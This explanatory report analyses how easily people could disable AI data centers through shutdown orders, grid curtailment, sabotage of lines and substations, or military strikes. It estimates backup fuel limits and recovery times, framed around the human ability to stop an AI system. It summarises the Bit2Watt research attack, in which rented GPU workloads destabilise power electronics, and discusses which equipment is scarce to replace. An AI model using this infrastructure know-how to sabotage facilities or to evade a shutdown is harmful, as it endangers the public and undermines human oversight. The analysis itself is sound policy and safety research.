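# How Easily People Could Disable AI Data Centers and Their Power Supply

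## What an AI data center needs to keep running

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings a few kilometers apart, full of specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. These chips are called accelerators, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs). Compute means the accelerators available to a developer, a country or an AI system, together with the facilities that keep them running. The largest sites need as much electricity as a big city. All sites are in fixed locations and depend on power, cooling, trained staff and spare parts, and people can withhold or destroy what they need. How easily people could do so, and how long AI systems would then stay out of action, matters to strategists who worry about attacks on a national AI project and to AI safety researchers who want to know whether humans could stop an AI system that worked against them.

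In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by switching off their power at the right moments. "We could just unplug it" has since become a stock reply to warnings about dangerous AI. In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that called on governments to shut down all large GPU clusters, cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, lower the cap as algorithms improve, and track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also accepted some risk of nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the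 war his policy might start. The 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) applied the idea to deterrence between rival states instead of treaty enforcement. In 2026 drones hit working data centers in the Gulf and in Russia.

### From the grid to the chips

Everything in an AI data center runs on electricity. Companies bring it in from the public grid through a substation, or they build power plants beside the data center (on-site generation). According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, they often do both at the same site. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the AI industry through satellite images, permits and company documents. When the normal supply fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carry the load for the few minutes that emergency generators need to start. The generators usually burn diesel and run as long as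 the fuel lasts. Operators often size them for the site's peak demand, but according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that.

An AI data center also needs cooling, because its chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat from such a small space, so pumps push a liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, and chillers outside the building release the heat into the air, in some designs by evaporating part of the water. The pumps and chillers also run on electricity, so the backup supply has to power them as well as the computers.

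A network joins the accelerators into one machine, and fiber lines link the site to its users and to storage elsewhere. The internal network can be very large. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta links GPUs in several neighboring buildings to train one model.

Staff and spare parts matter because accelerators often break. In a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 678 unexpected interruptions. Hardware problems caused 78% of them, and faulty GPU memory alone caused 155. Cooling caused two, and their list has no entry for the power supply. Large training runs therefore offer little guidance on what happens when the building fails, because their interruptions mostly come from broken parts inside a working building. Software can isolate a bad server and bring in a standby,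 but unless someone repairs or replaces the hardware, the number of working accelerators shrinks. In *AI Sovereignty*, a model of how states compete over AI, Clancy and Naugle (2026) add that creating a skilled workforce takes a country time and a lot of money.

In the same model, plenty of one input does not make up for a shortage of another. A country with many accelerators still reaches a limit if it lacks the water or electricity to use them. The rule carries over to a single campus, roughly as

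running share = min(power, cooling, network, working accelerators),

where each term is the fraction of what full operation requires. A site with every accelerator intact and 70% of its cooling runs at about 70%. Staff and spare parts work through time, since their absence lowers the four terms gradually. Whoever wants to stop the site needs to break one link, and whoever wants to keep it running has to maintain them all.

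### Training and serving

Companies use compute to train and serve AI models. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, over weeks or months. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests.

In most training runs, each accelerator works on part of one calculation, and none can continue until all of them have exchanged results, so one failed accelerator stops the rest. The developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and restarts from the latest one after a failure. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimated a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to restart, which left 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%. They then split the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model and its own share of the training data, so that a failure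 stopped only one group. The stall fell to 3 minutes and useful time rose to 80%.

Since the groups can sit in different buildings, a run that uses this design might survive the loss of a whole building at reduced speed. This is an extrapolation, because the Meta team designed the method for failed GPUs and servers. Neighboring buildings may well share a power supply, too.

A sudden stop destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, gives the loss as R × t, where R is the number of steps since the checkpoint and t is the time per step. Developers at the 100,000-GPU scale commonly save every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so a failure destroys at most about 33 minutes of work, and half that on average. Smaller projects can lose more. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports an average loss of 0.98 hours across 23 runs that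 ended abnormally on a 504-GPU cluster.

A one-minute power failure that the batteries do not cover delays a training run by nearly half an hour, because the run must also redo about 17 minutes of earlier work and spend some 10 minutes restarting. After a two-day failure, redoing that work and restarting add only about 1% to the delay, provided that the checkpoint survives.

Serving recovers from failure much more easily. A group of serving chips stores no lasting data of its own, so a failed group can restart in under a minute by reloading the model's weights, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If a group fails mid-answer, the system can rerun the request from the beginning on a surviving group, one of the two standard methods that *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on serving failures, uses as baselines.

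The surviving worker may be on another continent. *HACO* (2026) documents several commercial services, including Amazon's Bedrock, that already route requests between cloud regions. Distance adds very little to the response time. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word reply.

Requests can move only if the other sites have room. If a developer uses a fraction u of its total capacity and then loses a share s, the remainder can carry the whole load as long as u is no greater than 1 − s. Epoch AI puts the average power consumption of large AI data centers at 60–80% of capacity, which in theory would let a developer lose 20–40% before it had to turn users away. The true margin is probably smaller, because demand has peaks and some of the idle hardware is under maintenance. The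 energy forecast that Clancy and Naugle adopt implies more spare capacity, with serving hardware in use 40% of the time and training hardware 80%. Some customers also restrict their requests to one region, for instance because of rules on where their data may go. However, a developer short of capacity can halt a training run and use its accelerators to serve users. Losing a campus would then delay the next model, while the current ones would stay available.

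### Why the model can outlive the building

The model that Salpekar and colleagues mention has 2 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A checkpoint is several times bigger because it also stores the extra numbers per weight that the training algorithm needs to continue, but it is still easy to move. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that engineers write each checkpoint to fast drives in the servers and then copy it to shared or cloud storage. The copy protects against a fire or a missile only if that storage is at another site.

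Every site that serves a model has a copy of its weights, because it cannot answer requests without them. A model still in training could be lost if its checkpoints have never left the campus. According to Connor Martin's *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Amazon could not restore what it had hosted only at two of the cloud data centers that Iranian drones struck in March 2026, but most customers resumed work in other regions from backups or copies.

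Destroying a campus therefore removes compute but may well leave the model intact. That helps an owner who wants to recover, but anyone trying to eliminate a dangerous model would still have to find the remaining copies or keep them off other accelerators.

### Three grades of disablement and one yardstick

There are three grades of disablement, based on how long it lasts. An interruption lasts hours or less, an outage lasts days to weeks, and a loss lasts months or more, or is permanent.

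Outages differ in size as well as length, so a fair comparison multiplies the share of capacity lost by the time offline. One campus-day means an entire campus offline for one day. A campus with a tenth of its capacity offline for 30 days loses 3 campus-days, the same as a campus that is completely offline for three days. When capacity returns in stages, the losses from each stage are added together. Two days fully offline, ten days at half capacity and thirty days at 90% capacity make 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 campus-days, so the partial outages during a repair can add up to a larger loss than the initial blackout.

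The yardstick understates how much short interruptions disrupt training, as the one-minute power cut shows. The share lost also depends on whose compute is counted, since an event that removes a few percent of the world's compute may remove half of one developer's.

### A reference campus of one gigawatt

The worked examples assume a campus with a round 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of IT power, the electrical capacity that serves the computing hardware alone. The other figures come from Epoch AI's published ratios.

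| Quantity | Reference campus | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand of the whole site | 1.2–1.4 GW | lower ratio for giant cloud companies, higher for other owners |
| Accelerators | about 575,000 | 1 kilowatt per chip, times 1.74 for the other IT hardware |
| Racks | about 8,000 | 72 accelerators in each |
| Cost to build | about $38 billion | $26 billion for servers and network, $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities |
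| Share of the world's AI compute | about 3% | 1 GW of the 15.7 GW in Epoch AI's database, which covers an estimated 46% of the total |

The last row is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates its own coverage at 30% to 79%, which puts the share between 2% and 5%. The calculation also assumes that the campus has average chips.

Epoch AI's database currently ranks SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power. The reference campus is about four-fifths of that size. The ranking changes quickly. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts, behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order at the top is uncertain. The record for a single site has doubled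 every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest project in the November ranking should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, when a gigawatt campus will be medium-sized.

### Who could switch it off

Four kinds of people could disable such a campus, and they differ in what they control and in how much they would break.

- Owners and governments can order a shutdown. Operators can save a checkpoint first, nothing needs to break, and one order can cover every site an owner has. It lasts only as long as the people who gave it, or their successors, want it to. A government's order also stops at the border, which is why Yudkowsky's plan needed a multinational agreement and a threat against countries outside it.
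- Staff can refuse to work. The accelerators keep running on the day they walk out, and capacity then falls as failed parts pile up and routine maintenance lapses. Their leverage depends on how long they hold out and how quickly the owner finds replacements.
- Small groups of saboteurs, from outside or from among the staff, can damage equipment or the lines that supply it. They lack an army's means to hit many distant sites in a short time, so the damage depends mostly on how scarce the broken equipment is.
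- Armed forces can destroy buildings, at many sites if they choose. Martin describes data centers as big and immobile, and so hard to defend, and as expensive and labor-intensive to build, and so hard to replace. Clancy and Naugle point out that states also have means short of bombing, such as cyberattacks, economic pressure and campaigns that stir up local opposition to the sites and their power lines. A state that bombs a rival's campus has to reckon with retaliation, a cost that an owner who orders a shutdown never faces.

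## The grid connection and how it can be cut

A large campus takes its electricity from high-voltage transmission lines, which carry bulk power from power plants to cities. The lines lead to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage, and cables run from there to the buildings. The transmission network is a mesh, so when one line fails, the others usually take over its load. There are fewer routes close to the campus. Some campuses have their own substation, while others share one with nearby towns. Inside the site, operators duplicate the path again. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) describes two independent feeds to the computers as the usual layout in very large data centers.

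Supply can stop because somebody with authority orders it, because protective equipment reacts to a disturbance, or because somebody breaks part of the path.

### Disconnection by order

Grid operators have to keep generation and consumption equal from second to second. When they run short of power and cannot buy more, they resort to firm load shed, which means cutting off customers who pay for uninterrupted service so that the whole grid does not collapse.

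Texas added data centers to this procedure in 2025. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* gives the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), several ways to take a large customer off the grid, with varying amounts of warning.

- Firm load shed. Utilities must be able to curtail any customer that connects at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, and must have the necessary equipment in place before the customer connects. The act sets no minimum notice and asks the utility only to confer with the customer "to the extent feasible". Critical industrial customers and critical gas facilities are exempt.
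- Backup generators. This power covers new or expanded sites above a threshold, which is 75 megawatts unless the state's utility commission lowers it. If a site's emergency generators can carry at least half of its demand, ERCOT may tell it, after "reasonable notice", to start them or reduce its load. ERCOT must first have used nearly all the reserves it can buy.
- Paid reductions. Sites of 75 megawatts or more can sell ERCOT a promise to reduce their load in an emergency. They get at least 24 hours' notice and stay down until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely bring them back.

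The reference campus has a peak demand of at least 1,200 megawatts, far above the threshold. Under the generator rule, though, its owner could obey the order and keep every accelerator running. The Texas legislators wanted to free up power for other customers, and a campus running on its own diesel generators frees as much grid power as one that shuts down.

All of these powers also depend on a shortage of electricity. A government that wanted to stop an AI system through the utility would need some other legal basis, or the owner's consent. But because of the rule on firm load shed, when a large site connects in Texas from 2026 on, the utility will be physically able to cut power to that site alone, whatever the reason.

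Separate rules apply when a new large customer, such as a data center, wants to pair with a neighboring power plant that already supplies the grid. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the utility commission then has 60 days to rule on it. If the commission approves, it must require the plant to keep at least as much dispatchable capacity available to the grid as before, and ERCOT can call on that capacity ahead of an expected emergency. The commission may also require the data center to reduce its load at such times. The data center therefore cannot count on the plant in a shortage. These rules do not cover a plant that a company builds for a new campus.

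Most other large American grids answer to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to show that their rules could cope with large loads or to propose changes. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary of the replies, describes several offers of a faster connection in return for the right to interrupt it:

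- PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois and in most of Virginia, proposed services that let a site connect sooner if it accepts curtailment under certain conditions. The site would have to show that it can reduce its use within five minutes. A first failure to obey would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it.
- The Southwest Power Pool, in the central United States, proposed a service that takes a customer down to zero whenever the local price passes $25 per megawatt-hour. It already offers an interruptible connection that can last up to seven years.
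- New England's operator would require anyone who wants guaranteed service to bring new power supply.

A campus with an interruptible grid connection will occasionally lose grid power in ordinary operation, so its owner has to plan for that with generators, batteries or computing work that can be postponed. Some of these campuses will be better prepared for a hostile cut than a campus with a guaranteed connection.

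PJM would also limit how far on-site generation counts. A customer could subtract no more than 50 megawatts of its own generation from its grid use, with exemptions for some older contracts and for plants that also supply heat. A campus that needs 1,200 megawatts and generates 400 of them itself would count as a 1,150-megawatt customer. Under a companion proposal for emergencies, described by the American Public Power Association, PJM would order an area to reduce its demand if its utilities had not added enough new generation to match the peak demand of their new large customers. The reduction would be proportional to the shortfall and would come before PJM called on the customers it pays to cut back. States could then use PJM's registry of large loads to choose which customers must cut back. PJM asked FERC to let several of its changes take effect on March 16, 2027.

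### Disconnection by automatic protection

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that shields equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic controls repeatedly switched the line back on to restore service, which caused more short circuits, six in all within 82 seconds. Each one cut local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal for less than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centers, dropped off the grid.

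The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grid, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) that the line's protection had worked as designed and the utilities had disconnected nobody. The data centers had switched themselves to backup power, because their equipment is sensitive to voltage and does this at the first sign of trouble. Battery systems usually return the load to the grid within moments of the voltage recovering. Systems that combine a flywheel with a diesel engine typically stay on the engine until someone switches them back by hand. Some sites also had a control that counts voltage dips and, after enough of them in a short time, keeps the site on backup until staff reconnect it. That control accounted for most of the lost load, and about 1,260 megawatts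 did not return for hours.

The grid suddenly had more generation than it needed. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and voltage rose to 7% above normal before operators brought it down. Neither reached a dangerous level, but NERC warned that planners had always prepared for the sudden loss of a big power plant and never for losing this much demand at once.

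Data centers dropped off the grid again in February 2025, removing another 1,500 megawatts of demand, and on a larger scale on July 22, 2026. PJM reports that a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 that morning. Data centers with a demand of 2,970 megawatts switched to backup. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a net loss of nearly 4%, and operators needed nine minutes to bring generation and demand back within limits. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, thought the data centers had overreacted to an ordinary fault and said they "should not disconnect from the grid" in such a case.

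One broken line was enough to make load equal to about three reference campuses leave the grid. Nothing in the two reviews suggests that the computing stopped, though. NERC explains that data centers set their protection this way to keep their equipment from losing power, and in these cases it seems to have worked. POWER Magazine says the industry has been slow to address the strain on the grid because it does not appear as a problem in a data center's own event log. The worrying part for the robustness of AI compute is that every site in the area reacted to the same disturbance. For hours afterwards, sites that normally have two sources of power had only one, and a common generator fault or a fuel shortage would have hit them together.

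At first, NERC could only recommend practices to utilities and grid operators. Their replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures, according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). That document, dated May 4, 2026, was a stronger alert with seven "Essential Actions". Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that recipients had to answer 33 questions by August 3 but face no penalty if they fail to carry out the actions.

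FERC then ordered NERC to file binding standards by December 31, 2026. It issued the order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), on July 16, six days before the largest event. Data centers were not on NERC's register of companies that must follow its standards, so FERC (2026) also told NERC to draw up criteria for adding them. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the draft passed NERC's final ballot in October. It covers computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC sent a proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

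This first set of standards leaves out ride-through, the duty to stay connected during a short dip, which would have mattered most in Virginia. A PJM manager, Matthew Wharton, expects NERC to add it in 2027. PJM has gone ahead with its own version. Egan and Choi (2026), two of its engineers, presented voltage and frequency requirements in September, and The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* reports that PJM filed its ride-through rules in November, citing the July event. Such rules would stop data centers from switching to their generators at every brief dip, but they would not help a site whose line stays out of service.

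### A customer's workload as the trigger

A data center's protective equipment reacts to any disturbance in the power supply, including one caused by the computers. Ji and colleagues, at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, argue that someone who rents GPUs from a cloud company could cause one on purpose, without special access or breaking into any system. The attacker would run ordinary-looking work that makes the chips' power draw swing, which disturbs the inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to a grid. The distorted power can then trip the data center's protection and stop the computing. They call the vulnerability Bit2Watt and say routine monitoring would probably miss it.

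They tested the idea with mathematical analysis, simulations, and experiments on real GPUs and grid-connected solar inverters. Their main result comes from a model of a 1-megawatt power system that gets 90% of its supply from distributed sources such as solar panels. When an attacker controlled 1,000 GPUs, the distortion of the current, which measures how far it departs from a clean wave, reached 46.8%. The damping ratio fell to −0.27, and a negative ratio means that disturbances grow instead of dying away. In the most extreme simulations of large transmission grids, the sudden loss of computing load set off cascading failures with blackouts of more than 80%.

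These conditions differ greatly from those of a gigawatt campus on a continental grid. Ji and colleagues describe their model as a worst case in which all the GPUs act in step. At one kilowatt per chip, the figure used for the reference campus, 1,000 GPUs would account for the entire 1-megawatt system. On the reference campus they would be less than 0.2% of the accelerators, so an attacker would have to rent roughly the whole site to control the same proportion. Most large grids also still have many heavy rotating generators. Their inertia resists sudden changes, and inverters have none. The result seems more relevant to a smaller data center that runs mainly on its own solar panels and batteries and rents most of its capacity to strangers.

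AI data centers can cause power swings without any attacker. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists sudden disconnections and "significant oscillations" from large loads among the reasons for the May alert. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have developed software, chip features and rack-level energy storage to smooth the swings that ordinary AI work causes. Those measures might well reduce deliberate swings too, although methods designed for accidental swings could miss ones shaped to get past them.

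### Damage to lines and substations

Broken equipment must be repaired, whereas an order can be withdrawn and a tripped site can reconnect. On January 3, 2026, arsonists burned high-voltage cables in southwest Berlin. About 45,000 households (around 100,000 people), more than 2,200 businesses and 74 care homes lost power. The blackout was the city's longest since 1945, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute. DW (2026) reported that 24,700 households still had no power on January 6, when federal prosecutors announced a terrorism investigation. Crews finished a temporary repair on January 7.

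A far-left group called Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") claimed the attack, and the authorities judged its statement authentic. The group gave AI as part of its motive. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* quotes the group on AI's "insatiable" appetite for energy and reports its argument that the growth of AI-driven digital infrastructure, in Berlin and elsewhere, harms the environment and helps authoritarian politics. The quoted passages condemn this infrastructure in general and name no particular data center.

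Similar attacks had happened in the city before. In a written answer to a member of the city parliament, the Berlin Senate, the city's government, listed a deliberate attack on electricity pylons that caused a large blackout in the southeast on September 9, 2025, and a fire at transformer housings and a mobile phone mast on May 1, 2025, which the same group claimed. In the United States, gunfire damaged substations at Metcalf, California, in 2013 and in Moore County, North Carolina, in 2022.

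Small groups with modest means can evidently black out part of a city for days, but it is less clear whether they could do the same to a gigawatt campus. If a household uses about 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the 45,000 households blacked out in Berlin draw some 15 megawatts on average. The reference campus draws more than sixty times as much, so its supply runs through much larger equipment. Larger equipment is harder to replace, transformers most of all, so a repair could take far longer than Berlin's four days. But a company that has spent $38 billion on a campus can afford to guard the substation and pay for a second line.

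The Berlin attack was a protest against AI, but a data center in the blacked-out districts could have kept running on its generators until the fuel ran out, while most households had no backup power.

### What a grid cut does by itself

When a site loses grid power, the power term in the formula for the running share drops to what the site's own generators can supply. Suppose the reference campus loses the grid for four days, as parts of Berlin did. With full backup and regular fuel deliveries, it loses no campus-days. If its generators cover only 30% of peak demand, it runs at about 30% and loses 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 campus-days. With no generators, it loses all 4, plus a little for the restart. Most ordinary data centers are close to the first case. The largest AI campuses have less backup and are closer to the other two, so a grid cut alone can cause a substantial outage.

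A campus with its own power plants may lose nothing at all, provided that the plants can run without a connection to the grid.

Restoring full power to a data center can take longer than repairing its grid connection, because reconnecting a gigawatt of load all at once disturbs the grid as much as losing it. NERC wants utilities to agree on ramp rates with large customers so that the load returns gradually. This would probably add hours at partial load after each cut.

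How many other customers lose grid power depends on where the connection is cut. If a utility opens the switch to a single campus, or someone damages a line that serves only that campus, no one else is affected. Equipment farther upstream is shared, so an attack on it also cuts power to homes and hospitals.

Cutting off many campuses at once would leave the grid with too much generation. In the Virginia event, PJM lost nearly 4% of its demand without warning and restored the balance in nine minutes, so a grid of that size could probably drop three one-gigawatt campuses together without a blackout. On a grid with a total demand of 10,000 megawatts, the same three campuses would be 30% of the load, and the operator would have to disconnect them in stages while power plants reduced their output.

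## Backup power and power made on site

Most data centers have batteries, generators and fuel tanks in case grid power fails, and a growing number of new ones will have a complete power plant.

### The first minutes and the first day

After a grid failure, the UPS batteries power the computers until the generators run steadily and a transfer switch connects the building to them. From then on, how long the generators can run depends on the fuel in the tanks.

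The Uptime Institute certifies data centers and grades them from Tier I to Tier IV by how well they withstand failures and maintenance. According to the data center operator Flexential, a Tier I site may have neither UPS nor generators, while a Tier II site has both and 12 hours of fuel. Twelve hours is Uptime's minimum, according to the trade magazine Mission Critical, counted with the generators at "N" capacity, the output that the site's full load requires.

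Backup generators can run out of fuel before they reach any limit on running time. *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (Caterpillar, 2013) explains that, for Tiers III and IV, Uptime accepts only generators with no limit on consecutive hours at the load the site requires. It also cites ISO 8528-1, a general international standard with a limit of 200 hours a year, a little over eight days.

A data center needs fuel deliveries to run its generators for longer than its tanks allow, and after a wide blackout other sites with generators will be ordering fuel too. War can also make fuel scarce. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026), published a month after the drone strikes on data centers in the Gulf, reported that conflicts in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40% in the United States and up to 80% elsewhere.

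The handover from grid to generators sometimes fails. For their *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) asked 129 data center operators for the most common causes of their power-related outages. UPS failures were named by 39%, transfer switches by 34% and generators by 28%. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, by Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), 44% of operators said they usually install two complete sets of power equipment, and another 40% install one spare unit. But 89% of those who had suffered an outage serious enough to report thought that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it.

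### What a gigawatt burns

At the average use Epoch AI estimates for large AI sites, the reference campus draws between 0.7 and 1.1 gigawatts. At one gigawatt, a fair round figure, it uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day.

A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns roughly 35–40% of it into electricity. The generator therefore burns 0.25 to 0.29 liters per kilowatt-hour, and the campus would burn 6 to 7 million liters a day. A road tanker carries a little over 30,000 liters, so about 200 would have to arrive every day, one every seven minutes around the clock.

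A 100-megawatt data center needs a tenth as much, about 20 tankers a day, which a fuel distributor could plausibly supply for a while. At a gigawatt, even the 12-hour minimum is more than 3 million liters, and a four-day blackout like the one in Berlin would require about 800 tanker loads. Full backup at that scale protects a campus for hours, but longer outages would require fuel deliveries that few operators can have rehearsed.

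### Why some AI sites have less backup

Some owners of AI campuses have chosen not to have even those hours of backup power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a data center for very large training runs that has no on-site generation, no UPS and no duplicate power path for its GPUs. Microsoft instead chose a location with a very reliable grid supply, and says the design cuts costs and gets the site running sooner. It expects the site to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year, at the cost of a site with 99.9% availability.

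This makes sense for training. If the 53 minutes come as five separate power cuts, each of which adds about 27 minutes of repeated work and restarting, training loses about three hours a year, or 0.04% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues lost 20% of the time on 100,000 GPUs to hardware failures, even with their improved method, so generators would save almost nothing by comparison. Power cuts matter more for serving, unless the developer can move the requests to other sites.

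This reasoning covers only accidents. A deliberate four-day power cut would last more than a hundred times the yearly allowance for outages, and a company that saved money on backup would depend entirely on whoever controls the power line.

The number of training sites built this way is unknown. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk report that at some large sites, builders in a hurry copied the designs of cryptocurrency mines, which have little protection against failures. More recent evidence points toward Tier III. Microsoft required the developer of another campus to provide 99.999% reliability, or about five minutes of downtime a year. The developer told Malik (2026, *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*) that the extra engineering had delayed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028. Epoch AI found that the largest sites increasingly have too little backup to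 cover their peak demand. Together, this evidence suggests that thin backup is common but not universal among big training sites.

Actual reliability may be well below these targets. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and one person who finances AI data centers told her that some are running closer to 80% of the time. If that is right, such a site loses up to 73 campus-days a year to ordinary breakdowns. Training makes hundreds of thousands of GPUs start and stop drawing power at the same time, and these swings wear out nearby equipment. Operators have had to replace some of the batteries that smooth the swings after only months or even weeks.

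### Power plants beside the data center

Data center owners who cannot get a grid connection soon enough, or do not want to depend on one, can build their own power plants. In February 2026 the research firm Cleanview counted 46 American data centers with plans to do so. They total 56 gigawatts, about 30% of all planned data center capacity in the country. Companies announced 90% of these projects in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association.

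Much of the on-site gas power planned for data centers may never be built. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports 2 gigawatts in operation worldwide, around 7.5 under construction and about 114 in plans. The energy analysts at Enverus forecast that on-site gas will supply 22.5 gigawatts of American data center demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36% of the data center demand the country adds. Large companies have begun to sign contracts, though. Microsoft alone signed for over 5 gigawatts in 2026, according to the industry research firm SemiAnalysis (2026).

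Natural gas accounts for 29.6 of the 31.6 gigawatts of generators that Enverus expects data centers and other new industrial sites to need. The total is about a quarter more than the demand it has to meet, presumably because sites that make their own power need spare generators to cover repairs and breakdowns. The main types of generator differ in what they need from outside the site.

- **Gas turbines and engines** burn gas to turn a generator. Developers short of new turbines have also bought generators on truck trailers and turbines designed for aircraft or cruise ships, according to E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*. All of them need a pipeline, skilled mechanics and parts. People in the industry told Malik of cracked turbines and of broken cranks in small gas engines, damage they blame on the swings in AI demand.
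- Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They have no heavy rotating parts, but they need the same pipeline, and replacement cells as the old ones wear out.
- Solar panels with batteries need no fuel. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, the reference campus would need 4 gigawatts of them, plus batteries that can hold about 16 gigawatt-hours for the hours without sun, and more of both to get through cloudy weeks. Solar makes up 55–60% of companies' clean-energy contracts, according to S&P Global, but most such contracts pay for power that reaches the data center over the public grid, so they do not help when the connection fails.
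- Nuclear reactors typically run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings. S&P Global counts 30 gigawatts of nuclear deals from the past two years, but new reactors take many years to build. Most existing ones shut down when they lose their own connection to the grid, and all of them need licensed operators at all hours.

A campus with its own gas plant depends on the gas grid instead of the electricity grid. At ordinary pressure, gas takes up about a thousand times as much space as diesel with the same energy, so a campus burns gas as it arrives and stores little or none. If the pipeline stops, the plant stops within minutes unless its owner has another source. The two grids can also fail together, because some of the equipment that produces and moves gas runs on electricity. Texas exempts critical gas facilities from load shedding, and this risk is a good reason to do so.

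It is too early to know how reliable these plants will be. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk say that the risks are unclear, especially where a data center company, rather than a utility, runs the plant.

### The Daejeon fire

Backup equipment can disable a data center. On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon while workers were replacing UPS batteries. The data center houses much of the South Korean government's computing. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours and destroyed all 384 batteries. According to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*, the fire damaged 96 of the 647 systems on site, and staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution.

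Three days later the government said that full recovery of the 96 damaged systems would take up to a month, as Lee (2025) reported in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. Officials later revised the total number of systems to 709, of which 238 were working on October 11, according to Asia Business Daily's *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire... Recovery Rate at 33.6%*. By October 23 about 450 were working, and police had booked five people for professional negligence, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025). If every system counts equally and recovery was steady between those dates, a fire that lasted less than one day led to the loss of about 18 campus-days in the first four weeks, after which more than a third of the systems were still down.

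TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups, while Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that none had disaster recovery. These can both be true, because a backup is a copy of the data and disaster recovery is a second set of machines ready to take over. The fire permanently destroyed 858 terabytes of files on G-Drive, the one system without a backup, where civil servants stored their work documents. An AI developer would likewise lose any checkpoint stored only in the burned building.

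### Fires and power failures since 2024

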